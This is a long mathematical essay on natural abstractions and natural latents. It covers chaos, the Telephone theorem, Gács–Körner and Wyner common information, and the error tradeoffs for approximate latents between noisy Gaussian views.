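Wentworth planned to treat nonlinear systems as approximately linear near each state and apply the same matrix methods. In his September 2021 project update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that the plan had failed because of chaos. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a tiny uncertainty about the present eventually ruins almost every detailed forecast. Wentworth thinks this is a large part of why abstraction works, because the few quantities that chaos doesn't scramble are the ones worth summarising. A method that can't handle chaos would therefore miss one of the main processes it was supposed to describe.

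He had hoped to measure chaos locally, using something like a Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. But separation alone doesn't destroy information. If a population of cells doubles every hour and the first count is off by 1%, the absolute error also doubles every hour, but the forecast stays within 1%.

The Bernoulli map, a standard example of chaos, doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so that x stays between 0 and 1. In binary, each step deletes the leading digit of x and shifts the others up. Someone who knows the first ten digits knows nine digits of the next value and none of the value ten steps later. The Bernoulli map and plain doubling, x → 2x, both have slope 2, so a linear approximation within a small region doesn't distinguish them. They differ when the doubled value reaches 1, which may happen far from that region.

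Wentworth's own argument is more general. A chaotic trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point without ever repeating. A linear approximation describes only a small box around that point, but the trajectory leaves the box and makes a large loop before returning. So the approximation can show how fast trajectories separate inside the box, but not whether the system is chaotic or which information it will eventually lose.

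Replacing the local approximation with covariances over a system's full range doesn't solve the problem. The logistic map,

x → 4x(1 − x),

takes 0.2 to 0.64, then to about 0.92 and then to about 0.29. Zanette and Samengo (2024), in *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps*, show that successive values have zero correlation, even though each one determines the next exactly. In the long run, the values have mean 1/2 and variance 1/8.

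The correlation is zero because x and 1 − x occur equally often and lead to the same next value. Equal deviations of x above and below its mean therefore cancel in the covariance. This applies over any number of steps, so the best straight-line forecast of any later value is always 1/2, and canonical correlation analysis of two successive values detects no shared information.

A local approximation is wrong in the opposite way. The map's slope is 2.4 at x = 0.2 and −2.4 at x = 0.8, so within a small interval around either point, the current and next values are almost perfectly correlated.

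A real measurement reveals an amount between these extremes. Suppose an instrument divides the range into 1,024 equally likely intervals and reports which one contains x. The report contains ten bits of information about x, nine about the next value, eight about the one after that and none about the value ten steps later. Taking zero covariance to mean no information is therefore correct for the distant future but wrong for the next nine values.

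The correlations also depend heavily on the variables used to describe the system. Zanette and Samengo note that a nonlinear change of variables connects the logistic map to the Bernoulli map. Both lose one bit per step, but in the Bernoulli map the correlation between values is 1/2 after one step and 1/4 after two. In different coordinates, the logistic map is one of the Chebyshev maps. Yan and Beck (2020), in *Distinguished correlation properties of Chebyshev dynamical systems and their generalisations*, find that these have the lowest correlations of any maps that a change of variables connects to digit-shifting.

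Averages of chaotic variables can look Gaussian. Zanette and Samengo added up many successive values of the logistic map, and as the number of terms grew, the distribution of the suitably scaled sum approached a bell curve, even though the map is deterministic. The Gaussian model might therefore suit a system's large-scale quantities even if it describes the small-scale behaviour badly. But the model requires the averages to be jointly Gaussian, which a bell curve for each one doesn't guarantee.

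### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth turned instead to *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem considers a chain of layers M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on. The information that M_n carries about M_1 cannot increase as n grows, so it approaches a limit. In that limit, the only information that remains is in quantities that have the same value in neighbouring layers, written f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).

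In a box of gas, the layers could be snapshots at successive times, and the quantities that last are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Wentworth liked the theorem partly because finding such quantities means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than summing over every combination of values for the variables in between.

Neighbouring layers need to agree exactly only in the limit. Wentworth gives a linear-Gaussian example in which someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old pieces each time. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original's length is Gaussian with standard deviation 3σ. A single string ten generations later provides 0.46 bits about that length, and one a hundred generations later provides 0.06. The average length of the strings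 in any generation provides at least 1.66 bits, because each new generation has twice as many strings and so adds half as much error variance to the average as the one before.

The average is a mode whose per-step correlations approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls below 0.94. A mesh also has many parallel routes between two regions, so a similar effect may have helped the leading modes in Wentworth's network survive.

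In an appendix to their critique, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), Lang, Chan and Jenner point out that the theorem's f_n(M_n) is just the probability distribution of M_1 given M_n. Nothing in the theorem requires f_n(M_n) to be small, and even a chain that preserves every detail satisfies the theorem. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries, but he later accepted that this step came from intuitions about physics and is arguably false in general.

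The theorem is also about infinite distance. Lang and colleagues object that most interesting abstractions matter at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could matter in another galaxy. Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review*, adds that the theorem's statement about the infinite case is not the limit of sensible statements about finite cases.

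In the stationary Gaussian chain, modes with per-step correlations of 0.99 and 0.8 both vanish in the limit, so the theorem does not distinguish them. But at ten steps, almost everything the two ends share is in the 0.99 mode. The Gaussian calculation is therefore more informative in practice, although it covers far fewer systems.

Experiments on nonlinear systems have had mixed results. According to the 2023 appendix, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and largely failed. Wentworth had more success with a local version of the calculation in an image-generating network, but he didn't write up either experiment.

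A later essay, *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, restates the problem in terms of sensitivity. If a function from a million input bits to one output bit is chosen at random, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits can barely predict the output better than a coin toss. Most functions are like this, so the ones worth building concepts around should be the unusual ones whose output can still be predicted when a few inputs are unknown. According to the essay, the least sensitive functions of this kind, in one technical sense, are weighted votes. A linear-Gaussian network consists entirely of weighted sums, so it may start with an unusually favourable class of functions. The essay says a measure of sensitivity is needed that also covers quantities between the extremes, but doesn't supply one.

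### Where a linear approximation still works

Linearising is still reasonable for a system that stays close to one state. Wentworth required smooth dynamics, small noise and no chaos. In practice, the last condition mainly means that there is friction in most of the ways the system can move. Small noise keeps disturbances within the range where the system is nearly linear, and friction makes them die away before they build up.

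A pendulum shows how much the range matters. The linear approximation treats the force pulling it back as proportional to its angle, which overstates the force by only 0.5% at 10 degrees but by 57% at 90 degrees. A pendulum in a draughty room, with some friction at the pivot, rarely swings beyond the range where the approximation is good. If a motor drives the pendulum hard enough to swing over the top, it constantly leaves that range and can become chaotic.

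Wentworth's example of a solid object at a steady temperature also at least approximately meets the conditions, because heat moves each piece only slightly from its resting position. For such systems, he expected the method from his simulation to work directly and the covariances between distant regions to be low-rank. He expected the method to apply to few machine-learning systems, because it would require a large, deep network in which linear approximations are very accurate and, ideally, the variables are Gaussian.

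## Why no exact natural latent exists between noisy Gaussian views

Two noisy views that share information have no exact natural latent, even where the linear-Gaussian approximation is excellent. In the 1970s, information theorists proposed two definitions of what two variables have in common, one corresponding to the redundancy condition and the other to the mediation condition. An exact natural latent exists only when the two definitions agree, and for noisy Gaussian views they never do, however strong the correlation.

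### What both sides can compute with certainty

Péter Gács and János Körner published the first definition in the journal *Problems of Control and Information Theory* (1973). Alice computes a function f of her view and Bob computes a function g of his. They don't communicate, and their results must always be equal. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy that such a result can have:

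K(X;Y) = max H(f(X)), where f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of two camera systems from different manufacturers. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV", so their labels don't match one to one. But each system's label is enough to tell whether the object is a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person. If these three categories are equally common, K is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

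When X and Y have finitely many values, we can find the most informative f by drawing a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between x and y if they can occur together. If x and x′ can both occur with the same y, then f(x) and f(x′) must both equal g(y). So f must be the same for all the values of X in a connected group of dots, and the most informative f gives each group a different value. The groups depend only on which pairs are possible, however rare.

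This makes K extremely sensitive to rare errors. If the first camera system labels one truck in a million "car", the light and heavy vehicles merge into one group. A second rare error, confusing people with cars, would reduce K to zero, although the two systems would still agree almost all the time.

A fair coin flip X shows how abrupt the change is. If Y is a perfect copy of X, K and the mutual information I are both 1 bit. If noise replaces the copy with a fresh flip one time in a hundred, the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, but K falls to 0 because every combination of X and Y is now possible.

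Gács and Körner showed that longer recordings don't fix this, even though error-correcting codes can recover a message from a noisy channel. Their theorem concerns two long sequences built from independent pairs of the same kind. Alice and Bob can extract common information from the sequences only if the possible values of a single pair already split into separate blocks, as the road users did before the mistakes. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of the theorem.

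### What it takes to explain the dependence

Aaron Wyner proposed the second definition in 1975. It asks for the simplest latent that makes the two views independent:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), where I(X;Y|Λ) = 0.

The constraint in the definition of Wyner's common information C is the mediation condition with no error, so C is the least information an exact mediator can carry about the two views.

C also has a practical meaning in a broadcasting problem that Wyner studied with Robert Gray. A sender has to deliver X to Alice and Y to Bob, using one shared link and a private link to each. C is the smallest load on the shared link that keeps the total traffic at its minimum.

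Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy that is wrong a tenth of the time. The shared link then carries 0.87 bits per flip and each private link 0.30. Alice receives 1.17 bits to reconstruct X, which contains only 1 bit. The extra 0.17 bits are information about Bob's flip, Y, that she doesn't need, and they equal the redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X) of Wyner's latent. K, the largest load the shared link can carry without sending either receiver anything unnecessary, is zero here. Ahlswede and Körner showed that mutual information has a similar interpretation when a single receiver collects all the messages and reconstructs both signals.

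For the two noisy cameras whose feeds have correlation ρ = 0.8, the best latent is the quantity in the room that both of them record. The two feeds together reduce its variance to a ninth, so they contain ½ log₂ 9 = 1.585 bits about it. For any positive ρ below 1,

C(X;Y) = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

It is hard to prove that no other latent, Gaussian or not, does better. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) gives a new proof of this known formula. Standard minimisation methods don't apply, because a mixture of two latents that each make X and Y independent may not make them independent. The paper also shows that a well-known inequality gives only a lower bound of I/ρ on C, which for ρ = 0.8 is 0.92 bits, well below the true value.

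The table compares the three quantities, in bits.

| Pair of views | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and a perfect copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise replaces the copy 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Noise replaces the copy 10% of the time | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.145 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |
| Gaussian pair, ρ = 0.99 | 0 | 2.83 | 3.82 |

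In the Gaussian rows, C exceeds I by log₂(1 + ρ) bits, a gap that approaches one bit as the views become nearly identical. But for the noisy coin, the gap shrinks towards zero as the noise disappears.

With several modes, C is the sum of the formula over all of them. Weak modes take more bits to explain than strong modes that share the same amount of information. Six modes with ρ = 0.9 share about as much information as a thousand with ρ = 0.1, but explaining them takes 12.7 bits for the six and 145 for the thousand.

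### When the two definitions agree

The three quantities always satisfy

K(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C(X;Y).

Both inequalities hold because processing a variable can't increase its information about another variable. If f(X) = g(Y), the entropy of f(X) is the information that f(X) and g(Y) share, which can't exceed the information that X and Y share, so K ≤ I. If X and Y are independent given Λ, then X has at least as much information about Λ as about Y. The pair (X,Y) therefore has at least I(X;Y) bits of information about Λ, so I ≤ C.

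If an exact natural latent exists, the three quantities must be equal, at least for variables with finitely many values. Suppose Λ can be computed from either view and also mediates between them. Its entropy is at most K, the maximum for variables that can be computed from either view, and at least C, the minimum for mediators. Therefore C ≤ K, which together with the inequalities above makes all three equal.

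The converse holds too. Let W be the most informative variable that both sides can compute. Then

I(X;Y) = H(W) + I(X;Y|W).

If K = I, the last term is zero, so W mediates and is an exact natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example where an exact natural latent exists. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the drawing, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are the latent between the two finished pictures, because anyone can read them off either picture and they account for everything the pictures have in common. K, I and C all equal the entropy of the green lines. If the copier could turn any set of green lines into any other, even with tiny probability, K would be zero.

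A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, which includes *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, connected these classical results to natural latents. The mathematics of K and C was decades old by then, and Wentworth and Lorell had already defined their two conditions. The series identified zero mediation error with Wyner's constraint and zero redundancy error with Gács and Körner's, which lets people studying abstraction use fifty years of theorems about common information.

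### The proof for Gaussian views

Suppose the two views are jointly Gaussian with finitely many modes, and every canonical correlation ρ_i is below 1. Let Λ be any latent with zero redundancy error from both sides. Λ needn't be Gaussian and may contain randomness of its own.

Choose any event involving Λ, such as Λ being greater than 3, and let p be its probability given both feeds. Because I(Λ;Y|X) = 0, Bob's feed adds nothing to Alice's, so p depends only on X. Because I(Λ;X|Y) = 0, p also depends only on Y. Therefore

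p = f(X) = g(Y)

for some functions f and g. If p varied at all, f(X) and g(Y) would be two varying quantities with a correlation of exactly 1.

Hans Witsenhausen's 1975 work rules this out. He extended Gács and Körner's definition beyond variables with finitely many values and linked it to the maximal correlation between functions of the two views. A non-constant common variable can exist only if this correlation is 1. For jointly Gaussian views it is ρ_1, so no pair of functions, even nonlinear ones, is more correlated than the best pair of weighted sums. Since ρ_1 is below 1, p must be constant.

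The same argument applies to every event involving Λ, so Λ is independent of both feeds. Conditioning on Λ therefore removes none of the dependence between them, and the mediation error is I(X;Y). Unless the feeds are independent, Λ isn't a natural latent.

This result also has a more elementary proof. When every ρ_i is below 1, the joint density is positive wherever the separate densities are, so any value of X can occur with any value of Y. As with the connected dots, any function that can be computed from either X or Y alone must then be constant. The impossibility is not specific to Gaussian variables. Wentworth and Lorell point out in an earlier post that a distribution with no zero probabilities has an exact natural latent only if its variables are independent.

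Maximal correlation also limits how closely Alice and Bob can agree. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, observe that K is zero for most realistic pairs, so it is a poor measure of how similar the two variables are. They instead study how often Alice and Bob can agree if each extracts a single bit. If each reports only whether their number is above average, they agree 79.5% of the time when ρ = 0.8 and 95.5% of the time when ρ = 0.99.

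Adding more sensors improves the agreement but never makes it perfect. Suppose each camera has 100 pixels, all recording the same quantity, each with its own noise of variance ¼. The average over Alice's pixels has a correlation of 0.9975 with the average over Bob's. The two averages still fall on opposite sides of the quantity's mean about 2% of the time, and K is still zero.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* notes that the impossibility remains with many views, even if redundancy is relaxed to require only that Λ be recoverable after removing any single view. Redrawing one view at random from its distribution given all the others can't change Λ, because the other views already determine it. Repeating this for each view in turn can eventually take the system from any state to any other, so Λ must be the same in all of them.

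The only exceptions are systems with noiseless modes. If a mode has ρ_i = 1, both sides can compute it exactly. But conditioning on it doesn't remove correlation in the other modes, so a varying exact natural latent exists only if every ρ_i is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1.

### Is the result fatal?

If Alice and Bob live in a noisy Gaussian world, no non-constant latent can give Alice the exact guarantee in the translation theorem.

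Allowing Λ to be random does not avoid the problem. Karakasis and Saad describe a version of Gács and Körner's definition for continuous data that requires only that both views give the same probabilities for Λ. The proof above uses only the equality of those probabilities, so it covers this version too, and some tolerance for error is still needed.

Wentworth and Lorell intended the theory to have that tolerance. In their 2025 paper, they say that the interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate. One of their main examples is the temperature of a gas, which one can estimate from either of two separate chunks of the gas. They expect the two estimates to be approximately equal with probability close to 1, and the chunks to be approximately independent given the temperature.

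Another reason not to base a theory of abstraction on exact agreement is that K may depend entirely on whether a probability is zero or 10⁻¹², and no finite amount of data can distinguish the two. Two agents with nearly identical experience could therefore disagree completely about K while making almost the same predictions.

The approximate guarantee changes much more smoothly. Return to the fair bit that noise replaces one time in a hundred, and let Alice's latent be X itself. It mediates exactly, and Bob's view leaves 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. Now let Λ_B be any mediating latent that Bob might use. Given Λ_B, Y adds nothing about X, so

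H(X|Λ_B) = H(X|Λ_B,Y) ≤ H(X|Y) = 0.045 bits.

Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's almost completely, even though K is zero. Karakasis and Saad describe a relaxation of Gács and Körner's definition that predates the work on natural latents and also measures disagreement by H(f(X)|Y). It was intended for applications in data compression.

Gaussian views, however, force a tradeoff between the two errors. Suppose ρ = 0.99 and Alice's latent is whether X is above average. Bob's view leaves only about 0.15 bits of uncertainty about it, so by the same argument any mediating latent Bob uses would nearly determine it. But the views share 2.83 bits, and Alice's latent leaves 1.97 of them unexplained. A finer latent would explain more, but Bob would find it harder to determine. For a Gaussian pair, this tradeoff sets a minimum on how small the two errors can be together. The noisy bit doesn't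 have this tradeoff, and neither do distributions with well-separated clusters, where knowing the cluster can explain nearly everything the views share.

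## What an approximate natural latent costs

An exact formula gives the smallest errors a latent can have for two noisy Gaussian views. If the views have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the mediation error or at least one of the two redundancy errors must be 0.159 bits or more. The formula follows from an identity that holds for any pair of views and a theorem about Wyner's common information.

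### The sum rule

The two feeds together contain I(X,Y;Λ) bits about the latent, and Bob's feed alone contains I(Y;Λ). The difference is what Alice's feed would add for someone who already has Bob's:

I(Λ;X|Y) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).

For the other redundancy error, consider how much Λ and X together reveal about Y. Counting X first gives I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X), and counting Λ first gives I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ). The order makes no difference to the total, so

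I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

Adding the two equations cancels I(Y;Λ) and leaves the sum rule:

I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

The two redundancy errors therefore add up to the information the latent carries about the views, minus the information the views share, plus the mediation error. The derivation assumes only that these quantities are finite, so the variables need not be Gaussian. Sula and Gastpar use the same identity in an appendix to help derive a lower bound on common information.

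For the two cameras with correlation 0.8, the exact mediator carries 1.585 bits and the feeds share 0.737 bits. The difference of 0.848 bits is the sum of the two redundancy errors, which are 0.424 bits each. A constant latent carries no information and leaves all 0.737 shared bits unexplained, so the right-hand side is −0.737 + 0.737 = 0 and both redundancy errors are zero.

A latent can thus have redundancy errors because it carries more information than the views share, or because it carries too little of what they do share. For a fixed mediation error, the only way to reduce the total error is to make the latent carry less information about the views. Finding the best approximate natural latent is therefore a problem that information theorists had already studied.

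### The tradeoff for one Gaussian pair

The relaxed version of Wyner's problem allows a mediation error of up to γ. For a Gaussian pair with positive correlation ρ, Sula and Gastpar proved that the least information such a latent can carry is

C_γ(X;Y) = ½ log₂( (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) × (1−r)/(1+r) ), where r = √(1 − 2^(−2γ)).

A Gaussian pair with correlation r has γ bits of mutual information. If Λ is the best latent, the feeds still have correlation r once Λ is known. As γ rises from zero to I(X;Y), r rises from zero to ρ, and C_γ falls from Wyner's common information to zero.

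In the proof, a penalty of μ bits for each bit of mediation error replaces the limit on that error. For each penalty, no latent can do better than the best Gaussian one, so only a few covariances need to be searched. The bound is tightest at μ = 1/r, which is also the rate at which the information in the latent falls as the allowed mediation error rises. When r is 0.25, a small increase in the allowed error reduces the information in the latent by four times as much.

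Substituting the formula into the sum rule cancels most of the terms. The two redundancy errors must add up to at least

log₂((1+ρ)/(1+r)),

so the larger of them is at least ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1+r)). A lopsided latent can reduce one of the errors further. If Λ is Alice's feed plus noise of its own, for instance, Bob's feed adds nothing about Λ to hers. But the other error then has to make up the whole total.

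A latent that reaches the bound with equal errors is easy to write down. Give each feed variance 1, and let

X = σΛ + √(1−σ²) N_X

Y = σΛ + √(1−σ²) N_Y,

where Λ, N_X and N_Y are Gaussian with variance 1, and Λ is independent of both noises. In Wyner's exact solution the noises are independent of each other. Here they have correlation r, which is the part of the agreement that Λ leaves unexplained. Setting σ² = (ρ−r)/(1−r) makes the correlation between the feeds come out at ρ.

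With ρ = 0.8, the first small increase in mediation error reduces the redundancy errors the most. At γ = 0, each redundancy error is 0.424 bits. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits, about 7% of the information the feeds share, reduces each redundancy error to 0.258 bits, a fall of 39%. The mediation and redundancy errors are equal at 0.159 bits. Reducing the redundancy errors below that makes the mediation error the largest.

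At the balanced point, where the errors are equal, r = ρ/(1+ρ) and σ = ρ, so the latent Λ has the same correlation with each feed as the feeds have with each other. In the room with two cameras, Λ is statistically just like the feed of a third camera with the same amount of noise. Each of the three feeds explains the agreement between the other two equally well. Bob's feed would reduce the variance of Alice's estimate of this latent by about 20%, compared with 44% for the exact mediator.

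The following table gives both ends of the comparison for several correlations, in bits.

| Correlation ρ | Information shared | Each redundancy error with exact mediation | Each error when all are equal | Equal error as a share of information shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.424 | 0.159 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.183 | 15% |
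| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 | 7% |

The size of an error in bits is a poor guide to a latent's quality, because the errors are smallest when the views have almost nothing in common. At ρ = 0.1, the balanced latent has errors of 0.006 bits but leaves 83% of the agreement unexplained. Below a correlation of about 0.62, a latent that explains all the agreement has a redundancy error on each side larger than the total information the views share.

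The slope of the curve shows the same pattern. When the unexplained correlation is r, removing a little more mediation error raises each redundancy error by (1−r)/(2r) times as much. A latent that begins to explain a correlation of 0.8 at first removes eight bits of mediation error for each bit it adds to either redundancy error. With a correlation of 0.1, it removes only 0.22 bits. Strongly related views can therefore support useful shared latents with a modest increase in redundancy error, while weakly related views hardly support any.

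Outside the Gaussian case, the sum rule still holds, so every pair of views has a tradeoff, but C_γ has no known formula for most pairs. Gastpar and Sula note that one such pair is a fair coin flip and a noisy copy of it.

### Half a bit, until the noise disappears

With exact mediation, the redundancy error on each side is ½ log₂(1+ρ), which rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1 but drops to zero at ρ = 1. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* highlights the half-bit limit, which seems strange at first because one might expect a shared latent to become easier to recover as the feeds become more alike.

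Alice's and Bob's feeds act as two measurements of Λ with equal, independent and very small errors. Averaging them halves the variance of Alice's estimate, which for a Gaussian means half a bit more information about Λ. Making both measurements a thousand times more accurate doesn't change this, because Bob's still halves whatever variance Alice has left. His measurement becomes useless to her only when the errors vanish completely.

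As the noise shrinks, the half-bit therefore concerns finer and finer detail. If ρ = 0.999999, the feeds share about 9.5 bits, and half a bit is roughly 5% of that. Two people measuring a table with instruments accurate to a tenth of a millimetre will disagree about the hundredths, but this matters little to someone who wants the length to the nearest centimetre. The averaging argument doesn't depend on the data being Gaussian, though it doesn't always apply to data in well-separated clusters.

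Allowing some mediation error lowers the largest error but doesn't remove the jump at ρ = 1. The balanced error rises towards ½ log₂(4/3), about 0.208 bits, as ρ approaches 1, but it too is zero at ρ = 1. A researcher who requires every error to be below a fifth of a bit would accept a latent between two feeds with a correlation of 0.9 and reject every latent between two feeds with a correlation of 0.99. An error limit set as a fraction of the shared information would avoid this odd result.

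### Several modes at once

Real views have many modes, and a latent has to divide its permitted mediation error γ among them. Sula and Gastpar proved that, for pairs of variables that are independent of each other, treating each pair separately is optimal. The total C_γ is then the sum of the pairs' individual values, with γ divided among the pairs to make that sum as small as possible.

This result requires the pairs (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂) to be independent of each other. Suppose Alice has two random bits, X₁ and X₂, and Bob has Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ and Y₁ are independent coin flips, and X₂ and Y₂ are those same flips, both reversed if a third coin Z lands heads. Then X₁ is independent of Y₁, and X₂ is independent of Y₂. But Alice and Bob can each find Z by comparing their own two bits, so Alice's bits share one bit of information with Bob's. Canonical correlation analysis rules this out for jointly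 Gaussian views because it produces independent modes.

Removing a little mediation error from a mode adds redundancy error at a rate of (1−r)/(2r), where r is the correlation still unexplained in that mode. The rate doesn't depend on the mode's original correlation ρ_i. If two modes had different values of r, allowing a little less mediation error in the one with the higher r and the same amount more in the other would reduce the total redundancy error. So the best latent reduces every strong mode to the same level r and leaves out any mode whose correlation was already below r.

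Sula and Gastpar call this reverse water-filling. The mediation error assigned to mode i is

γ_i = min{ −½ log₂(1−r²), −½ log₂(1−ρ_i²) },

and r takes the value that makes these add up to γ. Each mode that the latent keeps adds ½ log₂((1+ρ_i)/(1+r)) bits to each redundancy error.

Three modes with correlations 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3 share 1.68, 0.49 and 0.07 bits, or 2.23 in total. With a mediation error budget of 0.48 bits, the level is 0.5. The first two modes keep a correlation of 0.5 and contribute 0.21 bits of error each, and the third contributes its full 0.07. The latent is two-dimensional. A budget of 1.29 bits raises the level to 0.8, which is above the second mode's correlation, so the latent becomes one-dimensional.

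| Mediation error allowed | Level r | Dimensions of the latent | Each redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 1.04 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.29 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2.23 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Including the third mode in an exact mediator adds 0.19 bits to each redundancy error but explains only 0.07 bits of agreement. By the point where all the errors are equal, at about 0.35 bits, the best latent no longer includes this mode.

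Errors also add up across modes, so a latent that covers many modes can have a large total error even if its error on each mode is small. A hundred modes with correlation 0.99 share 283 bits, and the balanced latent has errors of about 20 bits. Those errors are only 7% of the shared information, the same proportion as for a single mode. A theory of concepts that sets a fixed limit on error in bits will favour concepts with few dimensions, partly because errors are summed over dimensions.

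### How shared concepts lose dimensions

As two observers move apart, their canonical correlations weaken. The calculation predicts that their shared concept, represented by the best latent at a fixed mediation error, will then lose dimensions one at a time rather than keep all of them in an increasingly blurred form.

In the stationary chain whose two modes have correlations of 0.99 and 0.8 per step, with a mediation error of up to 0.1 bits allowed, the best latent has two dimensions when the ends are up to six steps apart. It has one dimension from seven to 101 steps. From 102 steps onwards, the ends share so little information that a constant latent meets the limit.

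The number of dimensions changes in whole steps, but each mode's contribution shrinks continuously. In the example with three modes, the latent carries 1.25 bits about the mode with correlation 0.7 when the level is zero, 0.46 at a level of 0.5, 0.25 at 0.6 and 0.03 at 0.69. The contribution reaches zero at 0.7, where the mode disappears.

Even the rate at which the latent loses information changes continuously. That rate is 1/r for the latent as a whole, and r doesn't jump when a mode drops out. The level does start rising faster, because fewer modes remain to share each increase in permitted error. When the number of remaining modes falls from three to two, the level rises one and a half times as fast.

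This makes the prediction awkward to test. An experimenter studying a neural network's representations would see a component gradually weaken, and with limited data couldn't easily tell a very weak component from an absent one. Even a clear result wouldn't single out natural latents, because the Gaussian information bottleneck also adds and removes modes one at a time, though at different thresholds.

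The latent a learner uses can also differ from the best possible one, because an ordinary training objective doesn't require a network to minimise the redundancy error relative to another observer. The prediction applies if something else, such as limited memory or noise in training, pushes learners towards these latents, but the Gaussian calculation doesn't show that anything does.

### More than two views

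An object can usually be observed in far more than two places, and for such cases *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* distinguishes weak redundancy from strong redundancy. Under weak redundancy, leaving out any one view loses little information about Λ. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die reveal its bias about as well as 1,000 do. Strong redundancy requires any single view to be enough, as when a thermometer anywhere in a bucket of still water gives the temperature of all the water.

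The two conditions coincide for two views, but they come apart quickly as the number grows. Let Λ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let each of n views be Λ plus independent noise of variance 1, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. The views are independent given Λ, so the mediation error is zero. Seeing all n views reduces the variance of Λ to 1/(n+1), and seeing all but one reduces it to 1/n. Dropping one view therefore costs

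½ log₂((n+1)/n) bits.

A single view leaves a variance of 1/2, so the error under strong redundancy is ½ log₂((n+1)/2).

| Number of views | Weak redundancy error, one view missing | Strong redundancy error, only one view available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 4.48 |

The weak error is encouraging for natural abstraction because it soon becomes negligible as the number of measurements grows, though it never reaches zero. With 100 measurements of the same quantity, losing any one of them hardly matters, even though each is half noise.

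How reassuring this is depends on what we want redundancy for. Weak redundancy describes an agent who has nearly all the evidence. Two agents with different sensors may each see only part of it, and the error then depends on the fraction they miss. An agent who sees 50 of the 100 views is missing 0.49 bits, almost the same as the half-bit error with two accurate cameras. If an agent misses a tenth of a very large number of views, the error is about 0.08 bits, however large that number is.

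More precise instruments don't make the strong condition hold. If each of 100 thermometers is extremely precise, their average is still ten times as precise as any one of them, so a single thermometer gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits about the exact temperature than the average does. If the latent instead records the temperature only about as precisely as one thermometer measures it, the redundancy error is much smaller, but the latent leaves some of the agreement between thermometers unexplained. This is the same tradeoff as in the two-camera case.

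*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* nevertheless uses strong redundancy, because the weak condition gives poor quantitative bounds and the strong one has usually been more useful in practice. Strong redundancy suits the bucket of water, where each region contains an enormous number of molecules and we need the temperature only to a few decimal places.

The mathematics is also less tidy with more views. Gastpar and Sula extend relaxed common information by replacing the mediation error with

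Σ_i H(X_i|Λ) − H(X_1,…,X_n|Λ),

which is zero when all the views are independent given Λ. For continuous views, H is the entropy of a density. But with three views, the coordinates that separate X₁ and X₂ into independent modes may not do so for X₁ and X₃. In general, no choice separates all of them at once. The single noisy factor is easy because it has only one mode to begin with.

### Can the random part be removed?

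The latents on the Gaussian tradeoff curve are stochastic, so even someone with both feeds can't determine Λ exactly. This raises the question of whether a good stochastic latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one, which Wentworth and Lorell offered a prize for answering.

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an example. A bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that the two are independent given the temperature, and that either one gives as much information about the temperature as both together. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, since neither observation gives its exact value. The deterministic latent would be just whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another commenter pointed out that this works only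 if fog and goose pimples have about the same temperature threshold.

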